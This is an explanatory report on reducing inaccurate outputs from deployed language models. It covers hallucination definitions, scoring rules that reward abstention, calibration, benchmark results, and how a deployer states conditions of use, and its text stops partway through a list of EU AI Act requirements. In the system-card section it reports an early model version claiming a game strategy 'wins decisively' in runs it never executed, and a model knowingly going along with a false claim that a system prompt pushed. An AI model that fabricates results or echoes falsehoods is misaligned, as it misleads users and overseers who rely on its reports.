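# Reducing inaccurate outputs from deployed language models: what developers, deployers and outside bodies can do

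## What inaccurate outputs are and who can reduce them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses those patterns to write. Chatbots and drafting tools run on such models, which write equally fluently whether or not what they write is true. An inaccurate output is one that is false, out of date, misleadingly incomplete or unsupported by the source it relies on. Hallucination is a narrower term for made-up content that the model presents as fact, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist. An assistant that repeats last year's licence fee from an old web page is inaccurate but has not hallucinated, because it did not make the fee up.

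Researchers use the narrower term "hallucination" loosely. It first meant text unfaithful to a source, then text false about the world, and on the strictest view it now covers only errors stated with unwarranted confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty and four said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters outside research because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check, whereas "I don't know" does. Abstention, when a model declines to answer because it does not know, is therefore not an inaccurate output, though the person who asked still gets no answer.

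### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

Some inaccurate outputs contradict facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to give it only if known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Other errors are mismatches with a document the model was given. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary claiming that the US medicines regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) call errors about the world failures of factuality, and mismatches with the supplied text failures of faithfulness. An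 answer can be faithful but false if it follows an obsolete leaflet. If it adds a correct statement that the leaflet does not contain, that statement is unsupported, and a reader cannot confirm it by checking the leaflet.

Outdated answers used to be true. If a fee rises in April, a model whose training text ends in March will keep giving the old fee. Misleadingly incomplete answers may be entirely true but leave out something the reader needs. For example, "You can claim this discount" misleads a resident if the answer doesn't say that the claim has to arrive within 28 days. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, has built an assistant called GOV.UK Chat. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that an answer marked inaccurate has often dealt with some parts of a question and missed others. Its engineers therefore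 score separately whether a response keeps strictly to the retrieved pages, whether its facts are right, and whether it includes all the necessary details, according to the service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

A remedy for one kind of error may not catch another. Comparing an answer with its source document reveals the vaccine error, but not that the leaflet is obsolete.

### Why predicting text produces plausible falsehoods

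In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer adjusts the model until the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text match the training text as closely as possible. In the training text, a date follows words like "Her birthday is" thousands of times, so the model learns to put a date there. But a little-known person's birthday may appear only once or never, and the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. It still has to spread its probability over possible endings, and most of it goes to dates that fit the sentence, nearly all of which are wrong.

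Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now use the model as a classifier: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and reject it otherwise. Try this on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it errors drawn at random. The share of errors in what the model itself writes then obeys

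error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling would improve the model's score. When both terms are small, the first term dominates, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write false ones at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

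*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first proved a more practical version for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. All this holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Models also copy the many mistakes that real training text contains.

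Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Cossio reports a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some question, but the proof counts any departure from the one correct answer, including "I don't know". As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator, that responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is not much use as a general assistant. The more defensible conclusion is that falsehoods come from answering beyond what the model has learned, and that a developer or deployer can choose how often that happens.

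Errors about a supplied document have another cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models may rely on whether a statement appeared in their training data when they should rely on the document.

More capable models have learned more facts, and some kinds of error disappear. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning step by step does not reveal a fact like a stranger's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that, for such facts, the information already in the model limits how many answers can be correct, and that extra computation without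 outside sources cannot raise this limit. If the limit is 30% and the model answers 90% of the questions, at least 60% of all the questions get a false answer. Later training can make false answers more common, because developers commonly grade models with tests that can reward a guess but give no credit for a blank.

The best current scores fit this account. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly.

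### From the developer to the user

Suppose a public office wants an assistant to answer residents' enquiries about permits and benefits. The office and its figures are invented. It buys access to a model from a developer, the organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others. The office is the deployer: it chooses a particular use for the model, connects it to its own guidance pages and decides which questions the assistant should take. A user is the person who reads or acts on the output, here a resident or a clerk at the counter. The ecosystem around them consists of regulators, standards bodies, independent testers, professions, courts and insurers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, make similar distinctions and add the affected stakeholder, who doesn't use the system but is affected by it, such as a child whose parent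 misses a benefit.

The invented assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 400 of them (4%) are wrong. If it runs every day, that is 146,000 wrong answers a year. But a resident who asks five unrelated questions has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors, and so has little reason to start checking the answers.

Each party can address a different part of the problem. The developer can change how readily the model guesses, but may never see the office's pages. The office can correct an obsolete page the same day, though it usually cannot retrain the model. Residents see one answer at a time, but only they know their own circumstances. A regulator or professional body rarely deals with individual answers, but it can change what the others must test and disclose.

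GOV.UK Chat is a real example of the same arrangement. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced its release in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, with answers drawn from 80,000 pages of guidance. The Service did not train the model. It first used the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Service's own work is to filter the pages, select passages for each question, screen queries and responses, and monitor the live service.

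A deployer that buys a model from a developer still faces the consequences of its inaccurate outputs. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, warns in its guidance on public chatbots that deployers find the outputs hard to predict, and notes that Air Canada had to refund a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. A deployer's good reputation can make the problem worse. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in an early trial dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted GOV.UK.

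### One set of answers, three error rates

A developer, a deployer and a tester who all quote a "hallucination rate" may be using different denominators. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. The 20 wrong answers are 20% of all questions, 25% of the 80 questions the model attempted, and 50% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. A deployer can use the first figure to estimate how many errors to expect from its traffic, and a user can use the second to judge how far to trust an answer. The third shows how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer.

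*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the last of these, with a denominator of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other things, reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. Two small models in its results were right equally often, but one abstained far more. The table compares these two with Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September 2026 on an earlier set of AA-Omniscience questions. Some of the table's percentages are calculated from the published ones.

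| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (*KGHaluBench*) | 39% | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B (*KGHaluBench*) | 39% | 59% | 60% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis) | 67% | 24% | 25% | 73% |

Fable does better than Llama on either of the other denominators, and does so on questions chosen to be hard for the best models. But comparing only their published rates, 73% for Fable and 30% for Llama, would make the small model look far more reliable. Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than that of its predecessor, Fable 5, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from about 22% to 24%. The newer model also answered more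 questions correctly, and the net score stayed the same.

A low rate can also mislead. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero on the first and last of these measures, so a rate should be reported with the share of right answers. Results also depend on which questions are asked. When Artificial Analysis removed the easiest ones from its benchmark in October 2026, most models scored lower even though they had not changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) stresses that the number of errors counted also depends on how an error is defined.

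Deployers' figures need the same care. GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate and answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures held for the same set of questions, about 79 in 100 would get an accurate answer. The invented office's 4% is a share of answers given, so it excludes questions that the assistant declines.

### What "experts recommend" rests on

The phrase "experts recommend" can refer to government guidance, a workshop report, a survey of specialists or the proposals at the end of a research paper. Any of these recommendations may be sensible, but a recommendation is not a test of whether a measure works, and the invented office could not use it to work out how many of its 400 daily errors the measure would remove.

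Surveys record expert judgement. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how effective they thought various safeguards were. Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. Saeri and colleagues describe the resulting probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. Both surveys cover AI risks far broader than wrong answers to enquiries.

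Research papers come closer, but many omit the decisive comparison between remedies. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, about 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would fix the error. Reviews carry over such gaps and add others by leaving out papers. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) started with 157 articles for *Hallucinations in LLMs* and kept 30. They dropped 58 because they could not obtain the full text.

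Results from live services have a different weakness, since several changes may contribute to an improvement. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, but the Government Digital Service credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models, so the rise doesn't show how much any single measure contributed. A proper test would put the same questions to the system with and without the measure, grade both sets of answers the same way, and count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones removed. Lost right answers matter because a system could halve its wrong answers just by refusing half of all questions at random.

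The main measures fall to the following actors, although who ought to carry them out is a matter of dispute.

| Measure | Who usually carries it out |
|---|---|
| Training a model to abstain when it does not know | Developer |
| Stating conditions of use: where a system has been shown to be reliable and where it has not | Developer for the model, deployer for the finished service |
| Retrieval (finding relevant documents for the model to answer from) and checking answers against them | Deployer |
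| Sampling-based detection: asking the same question several times and treating disagreement as a sign of error | Deployer |
| Co-audit tools: software that helps a person check an output | Deployer provides them, user works with them |
| Withholding doubtful answers or referring them to a person | Deployer |
| Monitoring: repeated measurement of accuracy after release | Deployer, with the developer tracking the model |
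| Independent tests, professional rules and technical standards | Ecosystem |

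## How developers train models to admit what they do not know

Whether a model abstains depends largely on how its developer scores it. After pretraining, the developer has the model answer many questions, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use scores on public tests to choose between versions of a model and to advertise it. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of this scoring trains models to guess.

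The usual test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average. Even a blind guess, with a one in 365 chance, earns slightly more than zero. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know".

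Developers can add a hallucination test to their evaluations, but the other tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored.

### A stated price for errors

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, *t*, into the instructions for each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and they state the scoring: one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

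*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the average score is 4*p* − 3. By answering, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, one that is 75% likely breaks even, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6. Ordinary scoring is the case *t* = 0, where errors carry no penalty. The penalty is one point at *t* = 0.5 and nine points at *t* = 0.9.

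Stating the threshold in the instructions matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. With a stated threshold, nobody has to settle on one penalty for every purpose, and a tester can check whether the same model answers fewer questions as *t* rises.

How well the rule works depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. If the answers it rates at 80% are right only 60% of the time, it will still give them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. There is also a commercial obstacle. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) observe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers are often unwilling to give up the correct answers that a more cautious model would withhold.

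### Three kinds of training

The simplest approach is to reward the model for declining to answer. A developer can put each question to the model several times, find the ones it keeps getting wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. The developer can also apply the scoring rule above during training, so that the model loses points for wrong answers and keeps its score when it declines. With either method, the model also has to learn when to decline questions that weren't in its training. If it generalizes too broadly, it starts declining questions that it would have answered correctly.

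A developer can also reward calibrated confidence. The model gives each answer with a number *c*, its stated chance of being right, and loses (1 − *c*)² points if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. The average loss is smallest when *c* equals the true chance. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60%, and about 0.36 if it states 95%. This training need not reduce the number of right answers, since the model still answers every question. Some right answers are lost when somebody uses the stated chances to decide which answers to withhold.

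Penalties for false claims suit longer answers. The developer splits an answer into separate statements, checks each one against a reference source, and deducts points for the false ones. A model can avoid these penalties by learning more or by writing less. An answer that leaves out the 28-day deadline contains no false statement about it but may still mislead the resident who reads it. So a developer who uses these penalties also has to reward completeness.

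Training models to admit faults afterwards has worked less well. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to "confess" learned to admit deliberate breaches of safety rules but not hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model cannot report an error it has no internal sign of.

### What abstention costs in right answers

The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the fewer right answers it loses by being cautious. A well-calibrated model can still separate them poorly. For example, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher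 confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

One review of published results found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. The review also included a simulation of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

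The table shows these results for 100 questions, assuming the 5% is a share of all questions. The last three columns give each policy's score with zero, one and three points deducted per error.

| Policy in the simulation | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
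| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 36 | 31 | 21 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 54 | 49 | 39 |

On an ordinary test the cautious versions score much worse than the model that answers everything, which is what Kalai and colleagues complain about. When an error loses three points, both cautious versions score better than that model. Better scoring can therefore make caution worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the number of correct answers that a cautious model withholds. To withhold fewer, the model has to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and this ability accounts for the difference between the two lower rows.

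The simulation may not reflect current models, because the named models behind the AUROC range include GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old. Newer models may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would make the loss smaller.

### What the developers report

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis. The test is closed-book, so the model must answer from what it learned in training, without web search or documents. Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49, meaning that its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 49 in every 100 questions. Its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both figures are percentage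 points, the net score rose by five points per 100 questions, but it would have fallen by seven if each wrong answer had subtracted three points instead of one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model. Fable is the public one and has additional safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, a change that the net score alone does not show.

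The next table shows independent testers' scores for the public versions. The Fable 5.1 scores come from Jackson and colleagues, who used the benchmark's original 6,000 questions. The Fable 5.2 scores come from Artificial Analysis, which used the harder set of October 2026. The figures for wrong answers and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong | Net score (errors cost 1) | Score if errors cost 3 |
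|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67% | 24% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, October 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which is equivalent to setting *t* at 0.5. If each error subtracts three points, Fable 5.1 falls below zero, so a model that declined every question would score higher. The last column is only a rough guide because nobody told the models they would lose three points for an error, and a model trained to take that penalty into account might have abstained more.

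Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model got half as many questions wrong as Fable 5.1, and did so on the harder set, but it still guesses a good deal. Its hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Fable 5 also tended to guess. It led the benchmark on accuracy and net score but came 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

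Anthropic's figures and those from the independent testers are not directly comparable. Mythos 5.1 is listed at 57 in the system card and Fable 5.1 at 43 in the table, although they share the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards can route a question to a different model, and Anthropic used only the public questions. Artificial Analysis checked 86 models on the October set to see whether they did better on public questions, which they might have seen in training. Average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

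OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven things to know about the safety of the GPT-6 Astra launch. They include cyber capability, resistance to misuse and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but none concerns factual accuracy. Astra came first on the original AA-Omniscience questions, with a net score of 44 at its "high" reasoning setting, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. It scored 43 at the next setting up, so longer reasoning did not help. Fable 5.2 did gain a little from extra reasoning, rising from 64 to 67 across its top three settings.

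Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the October questions, at 4%. The rate's denominator excludes right answers, so each model can have answered at most about 4 in 100 of all questions wrongly, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. Neither model has one of the top three net scores, which implies that neither answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. With three points deducted per error, a model with a 4% rate would overtake Fable 5.2 if it got half the questions right. The scores do not show whether the Gemini models had learned fewer facts or declined to answer questions they would have got right.

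### Stating uncertainty instead of staying silent

Yona and colleagues think the choice between answering and abstaining is itself the problem. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. Results on the AA-Omniscience benchmark give this some support. Jackson and colleagues reported that the best net score was 4.8 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Abstaining can remove wrong answers but cannot add right ones, so a model must get at least 67% of the questions right to reach a net score of 67.

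They conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones, and they propose a third option, faithful uncertainty, in which the model gives its best answer and words it to match its internal uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. The model that produced three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would then have offered any of them as a guess. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, and treat an error with an honest hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a diagnosis from a hunch, even though they don't expect the doctor to know everything.

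The proposal requires less of a model than perfect abstention does. To hedge faithfully, a model needs to track how settled its own answer is, whereas to abstain perfectly it would need to tell whether the answer is true. Hedging is also easier to reconcile with existing tests. A grader who marks only the date will give "probably 3 July" the same mark as "3 July", so a developer can add hedges without losing points on accuracy, but such a test does not reward hedging in the right places.

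Suppose the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 hedges the 59 answers it would otherwise have withheld and states the other 41 plainly. Readers now get all 75 right answers, compared with 36 when the model abstained. But 39 of those right answers are hedged, along with 20 wrong ones, so about a third of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 12% of the plain ones. The model is still poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and readers now have to work out which hedged answers are right.

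Expecting users to check a hedged answer is reasonable only if checking is easy. Suppose the invented office's assistant tells a resident, "I think the deadline is 31 March, but I'm not certain." A resident who follows a link to the official page is better off than one who got no answer. But if the date is wrong, a resident who trusts it may miss the deadline despite the hedge, and the output is still inaccurate by the definition used here. Yona and colleagues argue that honest hedging becomes more urgent as outputs grow too sophisticated for users to verify, but users who cannot verify an answer also cannot do much with a warning that it may be wrong.

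Hedging also fails to flag errors that the model makes consistently. If last year's licence fee appears throughout the training text, the model will give it every time, in wording that accurately reflects its high confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this limitation and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct. If a model instead hedges every answer, readers can't use the hedges to judge any particular one.

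The paper acknowledges that current models are poor at matching their words to their uncertainty, but it cites promising results from prompting, further training and the use of internal signals. Anthropic's own testing also suggests that there is room to improve. Anthropic was surprised by how often Opus 5 sounded sure of an answer when it was not. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. An early version of the model had rewritten a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. The tool described the model's internal state at that point as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

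In that case the model had an internal signal that its statement was false, but its wording did not reflect that signal. Faithful uncertainty is meant to close this gap. The example is weaker evidence that models can recognise errors in general, because the model had the whole session in its context, including the fact that it had run nothing, whereas a half-learned birthday may leave no comparable trace. Anthropic was also looking at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example does not show how often this happens.

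The case for giving a hedged answer rather than none is therefore good when readers can easily check the answer, but weak when they will act on it without checking. The stronger claim, that models cannot learn to abstain without also withholding many right answers, rests on evidence from older models and a simulation. The Gemini results give some reason to doubt it, and measuring how many right answers those models withhold would help settle this.

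### What a deployer cannot change

The invented office does not control this training. It can tell the assistant to decline when unsure, but the instruction works only as far as the developer has trained the model to follow it, and it cannot make the model better at telling what it knows from what it does not. Instructions can also do harm. Anthropic measured whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, and found Mythos 5.1 less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) steered the model towards a false claim, the model sometimes recognised that the claim was false but went along with it because it judged the harm to be low.

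A new model version can also change the office's error rate even if the office does nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer releases a less cautious version and the assistant now answers 300 enquiries a day that it used to decline, half of them correctly. Wrong answers rise from 400 to 550 a day, or from 4% to about 5.3% of answers given. Residents also get 150 more right answers a day, and the developer can truthfully advertise a model that answers more questions correctly. The office can choose between models, test a new version on its own enquiries before switching, and set its own rule for which answers to release.

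Closed-book scores are of limited help in that choice because AA-Omniscience tests recall, while the office's assistant answers from guidance pages. The assistant's accuracy depends mostly on whether it finds the right page and reads it correctly, and a model can get better at that while making more closed-book errors. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's simulated conversations it misrepresented files, search results and users' messages less often than earlier models did.

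Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 would read the available documentation before running a command in unfamiliar software. A supposed colleague had suggested a version of the command that would not have worked. Opus 5 did better than every earlier Claude model and came close to the maximum score, but it hallucinated more than Opus 4.8 on closed-book questions.

Recognising uncertainty still matters when a system can search. Yona and colleagues point out that a model must decide when to search and how to weigh what it finds against what it learned in training. A model that misjudges its uncertainty will search needlessly, as current search systems tend to, or rely on memory when it should have searched. The most useful test for the office is therefore to give the assistant enquiries that its guidance pages do not cover and count how often it answers from memory.

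## Stating the conditions under which a system is reliable

The invented assistant's 4% error rate is an average over very different questions. Before acting on an answer, a resident needs to know how reliable the assistant is on that kind of question. Conditions of use provide this information by listing the tasks, inputs and circumstances in which tests have shown a system to be reliable, and those in which they have not.

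Most chatbots display a blanket warning instead. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, an example in the company's design guidance, shows a chatbot in February 2024 with the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". A common wording today is "AI can make mistakes". Such a warning is true but applies equally to every answer. When one answer in 25 is wrong, a resident who took the warning seriously would have to check all 25 to find the error, and would then have little use for the assistant.

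### What a usable statement contains

A usable statement lets people tell whether their question falls within the tested limits before they rely on an answer. This version is for the invented office's assistant, and its details are also invented.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Opening hours, permits and the general rules of benefits. Not whether a particular person qualifies. |
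| Languages | English. Other languages are untested. |
| Inputs | Typed questions. No photographs or uploaded letters. |
| Date limits | Guidance pages as they stood on 1 December. |
| Measured error | Permits: 6 errors in 300 test questions. The true rate could be as high as 4%. |
| Known failures | Sometimes omits the deadline when a question concerns two benefits. |
| Outside these limits | Use the official form or call the benefits line. |

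The statement should separate untested uses from uses that have failed a test. Another language may work well once the office tests it, but a task the system has failed needs a better system first. Without the alternative given in the last row, residents would have to choose between a doubtful answer and no answer.

The office's managers and clerks need the whole table, but few residents would read it all. A resident asking about a benefit needs only the line on benefits and the telephone number.

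### Testing one category at a time

To produce the statement, the office first sorts the enquiries it expects into categories. People and software have to be able to recognise a category from the question alone, so "difficult questions" is not a usable category. Subject is the obvious way to sort enquiries, but language, or how recently a rule changed, may matter as much.

The office then draws a random sample of real enquiries from each category and puts them to the exact version of the assistant it plans to release. Clerks grade the answers against the official rules and count an answer as wrong if it is incomplete in a way that misleads.

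Testing a system on tidy, prepared questions can overstate how well it works in use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a randomised trial of medical scenarios with 1,298 members of the public. Models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but the gap shows how far a test score can exceed the results people get when they use a system.

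Suppose the office tests four categories with 300 questions each. The upper limits in the table are at 95% confidence.

| Category (all figures invented) | Answers a day | Errors in 300 tests | Measured rate | Upper limit | Wrong answers a day at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and appointments | 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Permits | 3,500 | 6 | 2% | 4% | 70 |
| General rules of benefits | 2,000 | 24 | 8% | 11% | 160 |
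| Whether a particular person qualifies | 500 | 102 | 34% | 39% | 170 |

The assistant answered all 300 questions about opening hours correctly, but its true error rate on such questions may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 22% for a true rate of 0.5%, about 5% for 1%, and 0.2% for 2%. If the true rate were above about 1%, the chance of a test without errors would be less than 5%, so the upper limit is about 1%.

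If a system answers *n* questions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It follows from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of no errors at error rate *p*, equal to 0.05, which for small *p* makes *np* about 3. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, or about 40 wrong answers a day for a system that gives 4,000. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 questions without an error.

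These limits hold only if the questions are independent and the clerks catch every error. Ten rewordings each of 30 questions do not count as 300 independent questions, and if the clerks miss half the errors, the 1% limit becomes 2%. Each limit also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so an office with 20 categories should expect about one of its limits to be too low.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of enquiries. The assistant got 132 of the 1,200 test questions wrong, or 11%. The test had as many questions from rare categories of enquiry as from common ones, which raised the rate. Weighting each category by its daily traffic lowers it to 4%.

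The office must then decide what to exclude. If it stops answering questions about whether a particular person qualifies, it removes 170 wrong answers a day and loses 330 right ones, about two for each wrong one. The error rate among the remaining answers falls to 2.4% (230 in 9,500). Excluding questions about the general rules of benefits as well would remove another 160 wrong answers but lose 1,840 right ones, more than eleven for each wrong one. The first exclusion is easier to justify than the second, unless errors about benefits do much more harm than a missing answer.

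A narrower exclusion may leave more of the system in use. If 18 of the 24 errors about general rules concern a single benefit that changed in the autumn, the office could exclude that benefit and keep the others. It should then test the remaining category on fresh questions, because drawing the boundary around errors it has already seen will make the rest look more reliable than it is.

### From the developer's tests to the user's screen

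In 2019, before today's chatbots, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting a trained model's limits in a short accompanying document called a model card. The card would list the model's intended uses and the uses outside its scope, and break down test results by group and condition. One of their examples was a model that detected smiles in photographs, a task narrow enough for its developer to test in most of the relevant conditions.

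Many developers adopted model cards but left the section on bias, risks and limitations incomplete. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had completed this section.

The leading developers now publish much more in their system cards, but the models they describe have no fixed task. The first problem is therefore that the results are less relevant to a particular user's task. The developer has measured a great deal, including closed-book recall, but has not tested the model on the office's enquiries or with its guidance pages. A contract term that disclaims accuracy gives the office even less information.

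Guidance and law are meant to narrow this gap. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, recommends that developers give the businesses building on their models the suggested uses, limitations and steps to reduce risk. For narrow-purpose models with openly available weights, it lists this as a practice beyond the minimum. The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, businesses need a good understanding of a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties. The list of required information in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* begins with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can include it and the acceptable use policies.

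Article 13 of the Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An assistant that only answers general enquiries would probably fall outside this class. The provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must supply deployers with instructions for use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must contain at least:

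- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
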